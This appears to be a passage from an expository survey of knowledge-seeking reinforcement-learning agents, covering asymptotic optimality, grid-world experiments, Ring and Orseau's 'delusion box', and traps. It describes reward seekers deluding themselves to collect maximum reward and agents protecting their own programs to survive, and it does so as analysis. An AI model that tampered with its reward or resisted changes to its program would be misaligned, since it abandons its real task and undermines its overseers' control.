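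BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its policy's value and the best possible value goes to zero when averaged over time. The gap can still be large during exploration. The result requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age, which holds for a constant discount factor but not for some discount functions that decline more slowly. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent can achieve this in every computable environment.

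Their proof applies to agents that always respond to the same history with the same action. Such an agent must keep exploring in case something has changed, and its value drops whenever an exploration phase is due. An agent that explores at random with shrinking probability can keep its expected loss small at every step. In *Strong Asymptotic Optimality in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter built one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. They prove that its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable stochastic environment, provided the agent plans only a bounded number of steps ahead.

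### Knowledge seekers in a grid world

Aslanides replaced the class of all computable environments with a much smaller one so that the agents could run in a web browser. The main test was a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, with one dispenser that gave a reward with probability 3/4. The agents planned by simulating possible futures a few steps ahead. Some agents knew the maze layout and had to find the dispenser. Others also had to learn the layout, and kept a separate Dirichlet belief about each square.

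In a version with a square that produced random observations, both entropy seekers stayed there and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored normally. The information seeker also explored far more than the entropy seekers when the agents had Dirichlet beliefs. In one run, the information seeker found the dispenser at step 72 and kept exploring. By step 200 it had long since visited every reachable square and was still looking for the little information that remained.

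Unexpectedly, among the agents that knew the maze, both entropy seekers collected considerably more reward than the agent that was trying to maximise it. Aslanides had no good explanation. The dispenser gave out reward at random, so it may have been the main source of unpredictable observations, which would have kept the entropy seekers there. If so, their success depended on the reward being random.

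These demonstrations agree with the theory but are only a mild test of it. The true maze was simple, and for the Dirichlet agents Aslanides replaced the exact entropy of the belief with a simplified measure based on where the dispenser might be. Exact information gain also takes more computation. With a list of candidate environments, worst-case planning time grows with the square of their number, while for a reward seeker it grows linearly.

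### False observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that a knowledge seeker has an advantage over a reward seeker because it has no reason to deceive itself. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. With every action, the agent can also give the box a program that changes its next observation.

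A reward seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it does this once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, if not sooner. For r = ½, that threshold is two thirds. An agent with a goal makes the box show that the goal has been achieved, and an agent that aims to predict correctly makes it show something predictable. Aslanides demonstrated the problem for a reward seeker by including a square that let the agent modify itself. Once the square was within planning range, the agent stopped searching for the dispenser and headed straight for the square. After that, it received the maximum reward with every observation and did nothing useful.

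If the agent in the hall made the box turn every room blue, a trip through door 1 would yield 0 bits instead of 1. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said more generally that such an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows what it would add. It may use the box to find out how it works, but will then try to observe the environment beyond it.

Ring and Orseau present this as an argument and not a theorem. They make it for an agent that already knows the true environment, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Their claim is also limited to saying that the agent will not use the box consistently. It relies on several further conditions:

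- **The box must not offer attractive noise.** Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker maximises entropy, so a box that produced random static would tempt it. Orseau accepts that one could call this self-delusion. The information seeker of 2013 has no such weakness.
- **The agent must know what its own program will do.** An ideal agent can work out the output of any program it gives to the box. A real one could write a program that scrambles numbers in a way it cannot predict, and an imperfect model might mistake the output for news about the environment.
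- **The agent's memory must be safe.** If something erased what the agent knew about door 1, the next visit would yield a bit again. An agent that collects a reward for each gain could earn the same bit repeatedly by arranging such erasures, although it would end up knowing no more.
- **The measure of knowledge must be out of reach.** If a program calculates the gain and passes it to a learning algorithm as a number, the agent has a reward signal after all, and could tamper with it.

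The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that plans with an exact belief and judges future knowledge by its present standards. It is weaker for learned systems that approximate information gain, many of which receive it as a reward.

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, a reward seeker with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it can guarantee itself the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. A knowledge seeker also protects its program, which it needs to keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for a general intelligence in the real world. Their reasoning shows at most that such an agent would stay interested in the world, not what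 it would do to the world in order to learn.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Thorough exploration is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. An asymptotically optimal agent, one guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in every computable environment, must test actions that might be better than its current ones, and in some environments such an action is a trap. Aslanides notes that this agent has to explore enough to fall into traps eventually if its environment is uncertain and contains them. Once the agent is trapped, all policies do equally well, so whatever it does counts as optimal. BayesExp and Inq can therefore satisfy their optimality theorems even when trapped. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike shows that asymptotic optimality implies regret that grows more slowly than time if agents can recover from mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions.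 No agent can guarantee such slow growth in environments with traps.

An agent that seeks only information has its own reason to avoid traps. It stops learning if it falls into one where its actions don't affect what it sees and it can predict what it will see. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This protection is weaker when the agent only suspects a trap, because it can also gain information by finding out whether the trap is real.

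Suppose the hall has a lever that either does nothing or locks the agent in a featureless room for ever, with even odds. Pulling it takes one trip and yields 1 bit. The agent has already tried door 1, so its only other source of information is door 3. With a fixed lifetime, it does best to pull the lever on its last trip, when it has no later discoveries to lose. With an endless future and a discount factor γ per trip, it pulls the lever once the expected gain from door 3 falls below

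H(p) (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the trap and H(p) is the number of bits that pulling the lever yields. For p = ½ and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.0198 bits, which the agent reaches after about 35 visits to door 3. If it is 99 per cent sure that the lever is a trap, it waits for about 880 visits and then pulls it anyway. A rich environment would delay the decision much longer, but the agent's caution lasts only as long as it has enough left to learn elsewhere.

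An information seeker also gives harm no special weight. If a one-way passage led to a hall full of new doors but with no food for anyone, the agent would take it. If an experiment would destroy something valuable, the agent would count that against the experiment only if the loss reduced what it could still learn.

A more cautious design lets a mentor do the exploring. The agent hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. It can then learn what the mentor knows without trying every action itself, but the guarantee is weaker because its performance is only certain to approach the mentor's.
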